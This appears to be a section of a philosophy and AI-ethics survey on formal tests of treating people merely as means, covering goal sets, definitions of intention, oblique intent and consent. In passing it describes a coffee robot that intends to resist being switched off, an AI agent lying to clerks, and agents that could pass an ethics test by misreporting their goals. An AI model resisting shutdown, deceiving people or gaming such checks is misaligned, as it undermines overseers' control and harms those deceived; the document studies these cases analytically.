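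They sketch a different definition for planners. One effect is a means to another if it is a precondition of some action in the plan and a later action produces the other effect. This definition requires no counterfactual reasoning and is easy to compute, but it gives poor results. If a robot delivers a parcel and then waters a plant, every precondition of the delivery counts as a means to watering the plant. Lindner and colleagues object that the definition ignores that different actions can serve different parts of a goal and that several actions can together be a cause. It also gives the wrong answer in the footbridge case, where the plan has only one action. No later action can produce the rescue, so the man's death doesn't count as a means.

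Any such layer must at least be able to read the agent's intentions and the prohibitions that apply to it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord show why intentions matter by imagining two self-driving cars that each have to hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. Only the other car complies with the doctrine, although the two behave identically. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord think a planner's intentions are trivial to read, because someone gives it an explicit goal.

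## Where the agent's goals come from

The Kantian test uses whatever goals the modeller declares, even though a planner's own goal may be easy to read. The declared goals decided the verdict in the example of Bob's flowers. They need not be the agent's real goals, and the action need not achieve them.

### Goals the action never achieves

Lindner and Bentzen count a person as an end if at least one of the action's goals benefits them and none harms them. This condition depends on the goal set and the affect relation but not on the situation, so a goal counts even if the action doesn't achieve it. In their model of the lever, pulling saves persons 1 to 5 and kills person 6. If *survive6* is added to the goals of pulling, person 6 is still a means under Reading 2, because pulling causes their death, but is now also an end, because one goal benefits them and none harms them. Pulling is then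 permissible under both readings, even though it still kills person 6. Lindner and Bentzen do not discuss this case, but the result follows from their definitions as printed.

The agent doesn't even have to believe it could reach the new goal. Under the equation *survive6* := ¬*pull*, pulling the lever prevents the agent from reaching it. Likewise, in the footbridge case, someone who pushes the man and lists his survival among the goals counts as treating him as an end, although the plan depends on his body stopping the trolley.

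The false goal also increases the number of people the meritorious principle counts as benefiting. With *survive6* in the goal set, both pulling and refraining are permissible under Reading 2. Pulling has goals that benefit six people and refraining has none, so the agent must pull, whereas without the false goal it had to refrain.

An obvious repair is to require that the action cause the goal that benefits the person:

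End′(p): a ⇝ g and g ▷₊ p for some g in Goals(a), and g ▷₋ p for no g in Goals(a)

Only the first half of the test changes. An agent that tries to hurt someone and fails has still not treated that person as an end, so the second half should continue to cover goals that the action does not achieve.

In the lever case, pulling does not cause *survive6*, so person 6 is no longer an end and Reading 2 again prohibits pulling. The amputation still passes, and so does the gift when both women's happiness is among the goals, because those actions cause the goals that benefit Bob, Alice and Celia. Bob's rescue of Alice also passes, since she would have drowned without it.

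That last result depends on how we write the equation. If we use *drown* := *accident* ∧ *refrain*, the rescue no longer causes Alice's survival, so she is not an end. This change in her status is harmless as long as the rescue doesn't otherwise affect her. But suppose Bob bruises her arm while dragging her out, and K gives her a minus for *rescue*. She is then a means under Reading 2, and the repaired test prohibits the rescue. Reading 2 also prohibits refraining under this equation, so Bob has no permissible action.

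A backup rescuer causes a similar problem. If Carla would have jumped in had Bob stayed on the bank, Bob's rescue is not a but-for cause of Alice's survival. Halpern's definition of actual cause solves this problem, because we can hold fixed that Carla did not jump and find that Alice drowns without Bob. A weaker requirement, that the goal only be true, would avoid both problems but allow irrelevant goals. A modeller could list "person 6 ate breakfast" as a goal of pulling the lever, and person 6 would again count as an end.

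The test needs one more adjustment to handle honest attempts that fail. Suppose a surgeon operates on a patient who will certainly die without surgery and will probably die even with it. If the patient dies, the operation did not cause his survival, so it fails Reading 2 under the repaired definition. Running the test on the outcome the surgeon expected doesn't help, because she expected him to die. A better test would be whether the action causes the goal in at least one situation the agent considers possible. The operation passes this test, but pulling the lever still fails because there is no situation in which it saves person 6.

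Olson's logic already contains a rule like the repair, under which an action done for a purpose causes that purpose. Olson explains that a rational agent must *take* the action to be a cause, but the printed rule omits this qualification. Under another of Olson's rules, if an agent performs an action that causes something, that thing is true. Together, the two rules imply that an agent who acts for a purpose always achieves it.

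The repair excludes impossible goals but not insincere ones. Suppose the AI agent that lied to the clerk Ann sends her a thank-you note when she signs, and the note pleases her. The lie causes the note, so if a modeller adds the note to the goal set, Ann counts as an end and the lie passes under both readings. To reject the note as a goal, we need to know whether the agent lied to Ann for the sake of the note.

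### Declared, stated and inferred goals

For a planner, the simplest safeguard against goals added only to pass the test is to use the same goal for planning and for the test. A plan has to achieve every part of its goal, so any addition would restrict which plans the planner could choose. If the goal were to save all six people at the lever, the planner would find no plan. If the goal included Ann's note, the planner would have to make sure she received it.

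A trained system has no file that lists its goals. Its designers choose what to reward, but it may learn to pursue something else that happened to earn the same reward in training. A language model will write out its reasons if prompted, but then the test's verdict depends on what the agent says about its own goals. An agent that used someone merely as a means could pass by claiming that the person's happiness had been one of its goals.

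The remaining option is to infer the agent's goals from what it does, or would do, in different circumstances. This requires a definition of acting for the sake of an outcome.

### Intention from utilities

With Max Kleiman-Weiner, Halpern (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, gave such a definition for an agent that has a utility function and assigns probabilities to the situations it might be in. The agent chooses an action with the highest expected utility (EU), its average utility over those situations weighted by their probabilities. It intends to affect a set of variables O by doing a if, for some alternative action a′,

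EU(a) ≤ EU(a′, with every variable in O set to the value a would give it),

and O is either a smallest set for which this holds or part of one. In other words, once those variables have the values the agent wants, it has no further reason to prefer a.

In one of the paper's examples, Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, will have lunch with Sibella. Suppose Rufus's death is worth 100 to Louis and Sibella's is worth nothing. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would have no reason to plant the bomb, so he intends to affect whether Rufus dies. He would still plant it if Sibella were going to die anyway, so her death is a side effect. Now suppose each death is worth 50. If only one of them were going to die anyway, Louis would still gain 50 by planting the bomb. He would have no reason to plant it only if both were going to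 die anyway, so he intends both deaths. The bomb kills Sibella in both versions, which differ only in Louis's utilities.

Whoever uses the definition also has to choose which alternatives to compare an action with. A man takes a job that earns him $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend, rather than one that pays the same and pleases his parents. Compared with not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. If we instead compare his choice with the other job, because everyone expected him to take it, he intends only to impress her. This is much like choosing a default in a definition of harm, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner likewise see the flexibility as useful.

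So far, the definition specifies which variables an agent intends to affect, but not which values she intends them to take. A surgeon who operates on a cancer patient intends to affect whether he lives, but she does not intend the death that may follow. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add that an agent intends a particular outcome only if it is the best one the action might produce.

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) object to this addition with the example of a video app that earns reward when its user watches. The app can keep him watching with addictive videos, but it earns more if he falls asleep with the app running. Because that is the best outcome, the rule implies that the app intends him to fall asleep, even though it cannot influence whether he does. The rule also implies that the app does not intend to keep him watching with the videos.

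### The garage fire and the coffee robot

Ward and colleagues keep the central idea but apply it to outcomes in particular situations. An agent intends to cause an outcome if another action would become just as good for the agent once that outcome was guaranteed under it. If several outcomes must be guaranteed together to make the other action as good, the agent intends all of them, provided each is needed.

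Their first example is Bob, who burns down his garage to collect the insurance. He knows the fire will also destroy Alice's car. To check the definition, suppose the payout is worth 10 to him, the garage is worth 4, and the car makes no difference to him:

| | Bob starts the fire | Bob does not start the fire |
|---|---|---|
| As things are | 10 − 4 = 6 | 0 |
| Payout guaranteed | 6 | 10 |
| Loss of the car guaranteed | 6 | 0 |

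If the payout were guaranteed, leaving the garage alone would be at least as good as starting the fire, so he intends to get the payout. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so he does not intend to destroy the car.

The result changes surprisingly little if Bob is malicious. Suppose he would enjoy the loss of the car. If we value his pleasure at 3, the fire is worth 9 to him. The guaranteed payout alone is worth 10, so it still removes his reason to start the fire, and he does not intend to destroy the car. If we value his pleasure at 5, the fire is worth 11, and he needs both guarantees to give up the fire. Bob therefore intends to destroy Alice's car only if he would enjoy its loss more than he values his garage. Ward and colleagues do not work this out, but it follows from the definition. It makes sense as an account of Bob's reasons, but it means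 that an agent can welcome a harm to someone without intending it.

In another example, a robot has to fetch coffee. It gets the beans, operates the espresso machine and resists anyone who tries to switch it off before it has finished. If the beans were already in the machine, the robot could skip getting them, and if nobody could switch it off, it would not need to resist. It therefore intends each of these steps as well as the coffee. Such steps are *instrumental goals*, which an agent pursues only because they lead to something else. The definition sensibly implies that the robot intends to thwart the person reaching for the switch, even though its designer asked only for coffee.

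The definition also handles the case of the two clerks better than the but-for test. When an agent lies to Ann and Ben and both sign, neither false belief is necessary for the signature, but either would have been enough. If Ann were going to believe the story anyway, the agent could have got the form signed without sending the email, and the same is true of Ben. The agent therefore intends to deceive each of them. If Ben is only a backup, it intends to deceive Ann alone.

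Ward and colleagues' definition does less well with the clerk who refuses. Suppose the agent thinks there is an even chance that Ann will turn the form down. The definition counts only the situations in which an outcome contributes to the agent's reasons, and Ann's belief contributes nothing when she refuses, so by this definition the agent does not intentionally deceive her in that situation. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition avoids this problem because it requires only that the agent intend to affect what she believes. The verdicts on the clerks are again derived from the printed definitions.

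### Intended outcomes are not all goals

The Kantian test's goal set should not include everything the agent intends, because agents intend means as well as ends. When Bob gives Alice flowers only to please Celia, he intends Alice's happiness, since he could have stayed at home if Alice had been going to be happy anyway. If her happiness therefore counts as a goal, Alice becomes an end and the test wrongly permits the gift. In the amputation case, the test can wrongly forbid the operation that saves Bob's life. If the model has a variable for losing the leg, and survival depends on it, Bob intends to lose the leg. Losing it is bad for him, so one of the goals now harms him and he no longer counts as an end.

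A better combination would use intention to identify the means and the utility function to identify the ends. Someone would be a means if an intended outcome affected them, and an end if the agent's utility depended directly on something good for them. Bob's utility depends directly on Celia's happiness and only indirectly on Alice's, so the gift is again impermissible. This works only if the utility function separates ends from means, which it doesn't when designers reward a robot for each step toward the coffee.

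Ward and colleagues draw the model as a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those that depend directly on it. They also prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a path of arrows runs from its decision through the outcome to its utility. This condition can be checked quickly, without any numbers. In the garage example, there is an arrow from the fire to Alice's car but none from the car to Bob's utility, so Bob cannot intend to destroy the car.

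A path does not prove intention. The paper shows only that for any diagram with such a path, some choice of equations and probabilities makes the outcome intentional. If Bob would regret the loss of Alice's car, the path exists because his utility depends on the car, but he doesn't intend to destroy it. The quick check therefore rules out intention for an agent that is indifferent to Alice, but an agent that cares about her requires the full calculation.

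### Reading intentions from behaviour

We can't look up the utility function of most trained systems, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version. We guarantee an outcome and see whether the agent changes what it does. If it does, it intended that outcome, provided, as before, that nothing in the guarantee is superfluous. For instance, we could send Bob the insurance money and see whether he still starts the fire.

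The two versions provably agree if the agent meets two conditions. It must be *robustly optimal*, meaning it acts in the best possible way after any change we could make to its environment, and it must drop its original behaviour whenever an alternative becomes just as good. These are strong assumptions. If Bob has not heard that he will get the insurance money anyway, he will still start the fire, and we would wrongly conclude that he wasn't after the money. An observer also needs the same causal model as the agent to know which change guarantees which outcome.

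The behavioural test could in principle show whether Bob cares about Alice. We cheer Celia up ourselves and see whether he still brings the flowers. If he does, he has some other reason, which may be that he cares about Alice. If he stays at home, he may still care about her a little, but not enough to bring the flowers for her sake alone.

Ward and colleagues applied their test to two kinds of system. For the first, they reinterpreted experiments that other researchers had published in 2022 on CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin while avoiding enemies. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin in front of the trained agent, it ignored the coin and ran on to the end. Guaranteeing that the agent would get the coin did not change its behaviour, so getting the coin was not, by itself, its reason for running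 there. An agent trained with coins in varied places stopped heading for the end once it had the coin, so it did intend to get the coin. A modeller who included "get the coin" in the first agent's goal set would have been wrong, even though the designers had rewarded the agent for getting it. Ward and colleagues did not check combinations of outcomes, because they consider doing so infeasible in practice.

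The second system was GPT-4, a language model long since replaced by newer ones. When asked whether someone having a heart attack should chew aspirin, it told the user to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the prompt added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that it intended the user to get medical help. In another test, they told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana", and it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana, but continued if the user had mentioned an apple. When they told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it worked toward "monkey" first and then moved on.

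The test gave the wrong result in a final example, in which GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. By the definition, GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised what the text was about until the user named C-4, or that naming it made harmlessness weigh more heavily than helpfulness. Either way, the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user knew how to make C-4. A prompt that mentioned C-4 without saying what the user knew would have been a useful comparison. The paper prints one exchange for each prompt and gives no counts of repeated trials, so these 2024 results illustrate the method but don't show how reliable it is.

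### Nearly certain side effects

Bob's excuse also comes up in criminal law, where the harm can be more serious. A man puts a bomb on his own plane to collect the insurance, and says he had no wish to kill the passengers. By the definitions above, he did not intend their deaths. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, explains that English law nevertheless allows a jury to find that he did, if death or serious injury was virtually certain to result and he knew it. This is called *oblique intent*. The US Model Penal Code has a similar category, acting "knowingly", which ranks below acting with the purpose of causing the result.

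Ashton adds it to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition. Suppose an agent does a in order to bring about some outcome o. For a chosen threshold C between 0 and 1, it obliquely intends a side effect s if either of these holds:

(a) P(s, if the agent does a) > C
(b) P(s, if the agent does a and o occurs) > C

Condition (b) deals with unreliable bombs. If a bomb has a 1.5% chance of exploding, the passengers will probably live, and condition (a) fails for any reasonable threshold. But the owner collects the insurance only if the plane explodes, and in that case the passengers die. Condition (b) therefore holds for any threshold, and the owner cannot use the bomb's unreliability as an excuse. By the same reasoning, Bob obliquely intends to destroy Alice's car, and someone who pulls the lever obliquely intends the death of the man on the side track.

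As printed, the definition is too broad, because neither condition requires the action to cause the side effect. If the model includes rain on the night of Bob's fire and the rain was certain, Bob counts as obliquely intending it. The bomber would likewise count as obliquely intending the death of a passenger who had already died of a heart attack. English law avoids this by requiring that death be virtually certain *as a result* of the defendant's actions, and the definition needs the same causal condition.

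With that condition added, oblique intent comes close to Reading 2. Both cover people whose fate contributes nothing to the goal. The main difference is that Reading 2 covers every modelled effect that the action causes, while oblique intent covers only those whose probability passes the threshold. Oblique intent also needs no utility function once we know one thing the agent was trying to achieve. An auditor who cannot determine an AI system's exact goals may still be able to tell what was almost certain to happen if the system achieved that one aim.

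### Whether the goals are really there

All these methods assume that an agent has goals to find. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. They criticise a measure by MacDermott and others that scores a system's goal-directedness by how well we can predict its behaviour if we suppose that it maximises some utility function. A mouse that heads straight for the cheese in a maze scores higher than one that wanders at random. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that such a score describes how well a model fits the system, not a property of the system itself.

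Their argument that causes the most trouble for the Kantian test is that the same behaviour can fit several descriptions of a goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it runs the same way in each case. A robot whose goal is to deliver a parcel behaves exactly like one whose goal is to deliver it and keep the cleaner happy, as long as the cleaner is happy anyway. Yet the test may permit the second robot's trip and prohibit the first's. An experiment can separate the two by making the cleaner unhappy, but it can't rule out other descriptions that predict the same behaviour in that case too, so the reliability of an inferred goal set depends on which alternatives have been ruled out.

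Rajcic and Søgaard are also sceptical about finding goals inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to identify the task from a network's weights. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about larger systems. The classifier may have been the wrong kind, as they concede, and other researchers look for goals in a network's activity while it runs rather than in its weights.

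Some agents have no plan to inspect. A *model-free* reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error which action to take in each state, then looks the action up without predicting what will follow. Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* that such an agent can still have intentions, much as people act intentionally out of habit. Its training rewarded certain results and made the actions that led to them more likely. They conclude that we may be able to call the agent intentional only when we consider it together with its training environment, and that explaining its intentions requires a model from outside the agent.

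Ashton and Franklin's argument conflicts with Lindner and Bentzen's view that an agent uses someone only if it *knowingly* affects them. A model-free agent considers nothing possible or impossible, so on that view it could never use anyone. If we accept Ashton and Franklin's argument instead, the causal model has to represent the training environment, and whoever builds it decides which people it contains. Ashton and Franklin also describe *shields*, programs that sit between an agent and its environment and block unsafe actions, often using a model of the world that the agent itself lacks. A shield would be a natural place to run a formal test on such an agent.

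Even a well-understood agent can intend something under one description and not under another. Khaitovich and Özgün (2025), in *Hyperintensional Intention*, give the example of a patient who will certainly lose his teeth without treatment and has an even chance of keeping them with it. When he agrees to the treatment, he intends to have a 50% chance of keeping his teeth but not a 50% chance of losing them, although he knows that the two are equivalent. They attribute this to what he can control, since he can reduce the risk to 50% but can't remove the rest. In the Kantian test, a modeller who wrote the goal in the first way would probably give it a plus, and one who wrote it in the second way would probably give it a minus, so the patient would be an end only in the first model.

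They also describe a citizen who pays her taxes to stay out of trouble, knowing that the monarch will spend the money on ceremonies. They say she need not intend the ceremonies. In Olson's logic, by contrast, an agent wills everything its purpose entails. Olson argues that anyone who is committed to a state of affairs and knows what it entails must be committed to that as well. If Bob can get the insurance money only through a fire that destroys Alice's car, this rule implies that he wills its destruction.

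## Consent, proportion and the word "merely"

Even if an agent's goals are known and sincere, the Kantian test can permit serious wrongs. Under the test, an agent does not treat a person merely as a means if at least one of its goals benefits that person and none harms them. The two examples below are not Lindner and Bentzen's, but the verdicts follow from their definitions as printed.

### A deceived patient and a paid donor

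Dora has a heart condition. She has refused a drug because it makes her drowsy, so her doctor tells her that the tablets are vitamins:

*falseBelief* := *lie*
*takesDrug* := *falseBelief*
*healthy* := *takesDrug*

The doctor's only goal is *healthy*. K has a minus for Dora's false belief and a plus for her health, so she is both a means and an end, and the lie is permissible under both readings. The care robot's lie to Mr Smith was permissible for the same reason, but he was only unmotivated, while Dora refused. Adding her refusal to the model as a background fact would not change the verdict, because no definition in the test refers to what a person has agreed to.

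Now suppose a surgeon overpowers Emil, removes an organ he can live without and divides it among five patients who would otherwise die:

*saved1* := *takeOrgan*, and likewise for *saved2* to *saved5*
*emilPaid* := *takeOrgan*

K gives Emil a minus for *takeOrgan* and a plus for *emilPaid* (his receiving ten euros), and gives each patient a plus for surviving. If the surgeon's goals are only the five rescues, Emil is a means and not an end, and the operation is impermissible. If the surgeon also has the goal that Emil gets his ten euros, Emil becomes an end and both readings permit the operation. Requiring the action to cause the goal that benefits Emil doesn't change this result, because the operation does cause the payment, and the surgeon may sincerely want him to have the money. The meritorious principle even requires the operation when the only alternative is to do nothing, because the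 operation now has goals that benefit six people.

Neither the size of the harm nor the size of the payment affects the verdict. It would be the same if Emil died of the operation, as long as he got his ten euros first and his death was not a goal. A surgeon who wants Emil to have ten euros passes the test, but one who pays him a million only because the law requires it fails.

### Weighing the harm

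We could replace the signs in K with numbers and require that the goals an action achieves for a person be worth at least as much to them as the harm it does them. Ten euros would then be too little for an organ. But a million might be enough, even if the surgeon held Emil down and operated against his will. The condition wouldn't help Dora at all, because her health is worth more to her than the drowsiness and the false belief together.

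A rule about proportion would therefore flag the most disproportionate version of Emil's case but miss what the two cases have in common, which is that neither person agreed. Most philosophers who try to explain "merely" appeal to consent or something close to it.

### Could the person have refused?

Kant says that the lender "cannot possibly" agree to a false promise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Onora O'Neill builds her account on this remark. She holds that we use someone merely as a means if they cannot consent, because refusing would not stop us. Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, says that a person can assent only if they know what is going on and have some power over it. Her test is to imagine that the other person knows what you are trying to do and could stop you. If you could not do it under those conditions, they cannot assent to it. For example,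 a lender who knows that a promise is false cannot accept it. If she hands over the money anyway, she is making a gift or pretending to accept the promise.

On this account, the taxi driver is not merely a means, since he knows what the passenger wants and can turn down the fare. Lindner and Bentzen also require the passenger to have the driver's earnings as a goal, but this account does not. Dora can't refuse a drug she doesn't know she is taking, and Emil can't stop the surgeon, so both are merely means, and Emil's ten euros don't change that.

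Kleingeld objects that Korsgaard's version misses some violent acts. An altruist could agree to give up his organs, so taking organs does not by its nature rule out consent. Korsgaard could answer that this surgeon takes an organ by force, which is impossible if Emil gives it freely. That seems right, but the verdict then depends on whether the modeller calls the action *takeOrgan* or *takeOrganByForce*.

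Parfit (2002), in *What We Could Rationally Will*, objects that the account forbids too much. In his example, you ask him whether Grey committed a murder. Grey did, and if you knew, you couldn't hide it from Grey, who would kill you too. Parfit can save you by lying. Nobody can consent to a deception while it is deceiving them, but Parfit thinks it would be absurd to condemn the lie for that reason. You would agree to it in advance if you could then forget the conversation.

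Korsgaard accepts that her reading condemns every lie. She replies that Kant's formula describes an ideal of human relations, and that we need special principles for dealing with evil, which may permit or even require what the ideal forbids. This reply covers a lie told to a murderer, but not a lie that keeps a birthday party secret, which Parfit considers just as innocent. A program applying her reading would also need the special principles and a way to recognise when they apply.

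### Could the person rationally have agreed?

Parfit prefers a different reading of "cannot possibly agree", on which it is wrong to treat people in ways they could not *rationally* consent to if they knew the relevant facts. In his example, an earthquake has trapped you and a stranger, Black, and rescuers can save either your leg or Black's life. You could rationally agree to lose your leg, because you have sufficient reason to give Black's well-being as much weight as your own, but Black could not rationally agree to die to save your leg. The rescuers should therefore save Black, whether or not you consent.

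Unlike the Kantian test, this principle takes the size of each harm into account. But Emil could rationally give up an organ he can live without to save five people, so the principle seems to wrongly permit the surgeon to take it without paying him. Parfit adds that the person must have been able to agree rationally in advance, with no right to withdraw. He argues that this condition rules out almost all rape, because whether someone consents at the time changes the nature of a sexual act. He thinks losing a leg is different, and losing an organ presumably is too. Dora could probably have agreed rationally to a deception that protects her heart, so the principle also permits her doctor's lie. Parfit concedes that critics may find his principle too paternalistic when an act affects only one person.

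Kleingeld (2024), in *Agents, Actions, and Mere Means*, objects that a similar account by Claudia Blöser would abolish strict duties. The account would apparently let us steal from rich misers to help the poor, since the misers ought to agree. Parfit's best reply relies on the earthquake case. When people's interests conflict, there may be no act to which everyone would actually consent, so a rule requiring such consent would forbid every option.

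### The gangster's coffee

Parfit also separates treating someone merely as a means from acting wrongly. In a later definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we treat someone merely as a means if we use them and regard them as a mere tool, ignoring their well-being and moral claims. For example, a gangster regards a barista this way and would treat her however best served his interests, but today that means buying a coffee, so he pays for it. By this definition he treats her merely as a means, although he does nothing wrong.

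The same would be true of a gangster in a taxi. Dora's doctor cares about her, so she is not merely a means, although the lie may be wrong for some other reason. The surgeon who wants Emil to have ten euros shows a little concern for him. But Parfit requires moral concern to guide how we treat the person "in sufficiently important ways", and wanting Emil to have ten euros does not seem important enough.

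The main objection is that the definition excludes Kant's own example. Suppose the lying borrower would not lie if doing so would bankrupt the lender. He doesn't regard the lender as a mere tool, yet Kant says he uses the lender merely as a means. Parfit can reply that the lie is still wrong because the lender could not rationally agree to it, but then we can no longer use the word "merely" to identify the wrong acts.

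If Parfit is right that attitudes and acts need separate judgments, the Kantian test is wrong to judge an act by the attitude behind it. Under the test, Bob may not give Alice flowers if his only aim is to please Celia. The fault, if there is one, is in how Bob regards Alice, and he would not correct it by withholding the flowers.

### Could the person share the goal?

Samuel Kerstein, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, sets out another account there, based on Kant's remark that the lender cannot "contain the end" of a false promise. An agent uses you merely as a means if you cannot share the immediate goal the agent is using you to achieve. You cannot share it if two things are true:

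1. You have a goal of your own that you could not rationally pursue together with the agent's.
2. You would be unwilling to give up your goal even if you knew the likely effects of the agent's success.

The taxi driver can share the passenger's goal of crossing town because it doesn't conflict with any of his own. Emil wants to keep his organ. If he would still want to after hearing about the five patients, he cannot share the surgeon's goal, and the surgeon uses him merely as a means. The same holds for Dora if she would rather stay off the drug even knowing what it would do for her. If she refused only because nobody had explained her illness, this account does not rule out lying to her. It also does not rule out using force on Emil if he would have volunteered.

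Kerstein raises the main objection himself. Two players each want to win a title that only one can hold. Neither can share the other's goal, so on this account each treats the other merely as a means, even if both play fairly. We could make an exception for competitions people enter freely, but that would bring back consent, which the account was meant to replace.

According to Kleingeld, Kerstein also recommends treating the prohibition as a strong reason that other moral reasons can outweigh. This would allow for proportion, since using one person without consent might be permissible if it saved a million people from a nuclear war. Kleingeld points out that treating the prohibition this way also abandons the word "never" in Kant's formula.

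### Would the agent have taken no for an answer?

On Kleingeld's own account, consent has to limit what the agent is prepared to do. An agent uses someone merely as a means if it uses them without making that use conditional, as a matter of moral principle, on their genuine consent to being used in that way for that purpose.

Kleingeld illustrates the difference with a genocidal dictator who subjects prisoners to dangerous medical experiments. One prisoner, a committed utilitarian, agrees to take part because the results will help many people. The dictator would have used him anyway, so Kleingeld thinks the dictator uses him merely as a means, like the others. Likewise, a master who lets his slaves rest at midday gives them something they want, but the decision is still entirely his.

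A taxi passenger who would have pulled a gun if the driver had refused uses him merely as a means, even if the driver gladly accepts the fare, but a passenger who would have found another taxi does not. Kleingeld lists deception and taking organs without consent among the acts that always use someone merely as a means, so Dora's doctor and Emil's surgeon both act wrongly. The surgeon would still act wrongly if Emil had a duty to help the five, because Kleingeld holds that we may not even trick an egoist into supporting a good cause.

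| Account | Taxi driver merely a means? | Dora? | Emil, with ten euros as a goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kantian test | yes, unless a goal benefits him | no | no |
| Possible consent | no | yes | yes |
| Rational consent | no | probably not | probably not |
| Regarded as a mere tool | only if the passenger sees him so | no | probably |
| Shareable goals | no | if she would still refuse | if he would still refuse |
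| Consent as a condition | only if the passenger would override a refusal | yes | yes |

Kerstein objects to actual-consent accounts with the case of an unconscious patient whom only an experimental treatment can save. The doctor gives the treatment and includes the patient in a study. Kleingeld replies that we may presume consent to life-saving treatment unless we learn otherwise. The presumption does not cover the study, so researchers should ask the patient afterward and remove the data if the patient refuses.

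A more trivial case is harder to answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who positions herself so that another person's body keeps the light out of her eyes. She uses him without asking, but it seems absurd to say she wrongs him. Kleingeld could presume his consent too, but the natural reason to presume it is that the imposition is so small, so proportion would help decide when an agent has to ask for consent.

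### What a program would need to know about consent

A first attempt at a formal rule would give each person p a variable *agrees*ₚ and replace the condition about goals:

Meansₙ(p) → *agrees*ₚ

The variable has to record agreement to a particular use for a particular purpose. Dora agreed to swallow the tablets, but not to take the drug. It also isn't enough that nobody objected. Kleingeld describes a man who resuscitates an unconscious jogger solely because he wants to become famous. He may presume that she consents to the resuscitation, but not to his posting pictures of it.

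The agreement also has to be genuine. It can be genuine even if the agent's own action caused it, as when a taxi driver agrees because the passenger offers him a fare. Telling an offer from a threat requires a judgment about how well off the person would have been if the agent had stayed away, much like the default in a definition of harm. But that comparison doesn't settle every case. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a rich man offers to pay for a poor mother's children to attend excellent schools if she becomes his personal slave. He doesn't threaten to leave her worse off than if they had never met, and she understands the terms. Kleingeld thinks that workers whom poverty forces into sweatshops do not genuinely consent, though she recognises that this is debatable.

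The program may also be wrong about who agreed. Kleingeld imagines a careful medical researcher who receives a consent form from a volunteer's identical twin, and she thinks the researcher does nothing wrong. A model of what the agent considers possible gives the same result, because in it the volunteer agreed. But it also gives that result for an agent who ignores obvious signs of reluctance and believes the person agreed. Kleingeld holds that such an agent is responsible for the mistake and may be using the person merely as a means. The model would need to include the agent's evidence to distinguish the two cases.

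Even with a reliable record of consent, the rule above would clear the dictator of using the volunteer merely as a means. To exclude her, we have to ask whether the agent would still have acted if the person had refused. The natural check is to force *agrees*ₚ to be false and see whether the action still takes place. In Lindner and Bentzen's models it always does, because the situation fixes the actions and they have no equations. Every taxi passenger would therefore appear willing to override the driver. The model needs an equation for the agent's choice, such as

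*ride* := *needsRide* ∧ *driverAgrees*.

With a planner, we can run this check directly. We change the description so that the cleaner refuses to press the lift button, then run the planner again and see whether the new plan still uses her. A plan that waits for someone else to press the button passes. This shows what the planner does when someone refuses, but not why. A robot without an arm may leave the cleaner alone because it has no way to make her help. Kleingeld says that a dictator who used only volunteers because it amused her would still use them merely as means. We could run the planner again with force or deception among its available actions, but no finite set of trials would prove that it respects consent as a principle. The closest a designer can come may be a fixed rule that excludes any plan that uses a person who has refused, whatever the plan's benefits.

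Kleingeld's account also requires separate verdicts on whether the agent uses someone merely as a means and whether the action is permissible, while the Kantian test gives only one verdict. The man who saves the jogger to become famous uses her merely as a means, but resuscitating her is still permissible. On Kleingeld's reading, Kant's ban on using people merely as means rules out an outward action only if nobody could perform it without using someone that way, though other parts of his formula may still forbid it. To apply this, a program would have to check every purpose an agent could have, not just the declared goals. The Kantian test's own conditions would then never strictly forbid taking Emil's organ, because the operation passes when his ten euros are among the goals.

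### Other people's plans

These conditions on consent apply only to people the agent uses. *The Use of the Formula of Humanity* objects that if Kant's whole formula is about use, as Kleingeld's reading seems to imply, we have no positive duties to people we don't use. Kleingeld holds that only the formula's last clause is limited to use. Either way, a rule about use doesn't require the robot to have the consent of the woman waiting on the second floor, because its trip doesn't use her.

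Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, propose an autonomy principle that could cover her. It forbids action plans that interfere with other people's plans without their consent, whether or not the action plan uses anyone as a means. The principle permits the taxi ride because the ride is part of the driver's plan for the day. It forbids the lie to Dora because she planned to stay off the drug, and the operation on Emil because he planned to keep his organ, however much the surgeon pays him.

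The agent doesn't know strangers' plans. If a program considers only the plans in its model, the robot's trip can't count as interfering with a woman who has no recorded plan, so it passes the test. If the program considers every plan she might have, almost any trip could interfere with one of them, and so could the robot's staying where it is. A workable program would have to attribute likely plans to people. It is safe to assume that strangers want to keep their organs, and reasonable to assume that someone standing at a lift wants to ride in it. Someone still has to decide how likely a plan must be before the robot has to respect it.

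Besides knowing people's plans, the program needs a rule for deciding whose plan should give way. Parfit lists acts that may be permissible without the other person's consent, such as marrying the person they love, advising a publisher against their book or taking the last life jacket before they reach it. Each can ruin a plan the agent knows about. Similarly, if the robot and the woman are both trying to take the last space in the lift, one of them has to wait.

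## Whether the test detects side effects on uninvolved people

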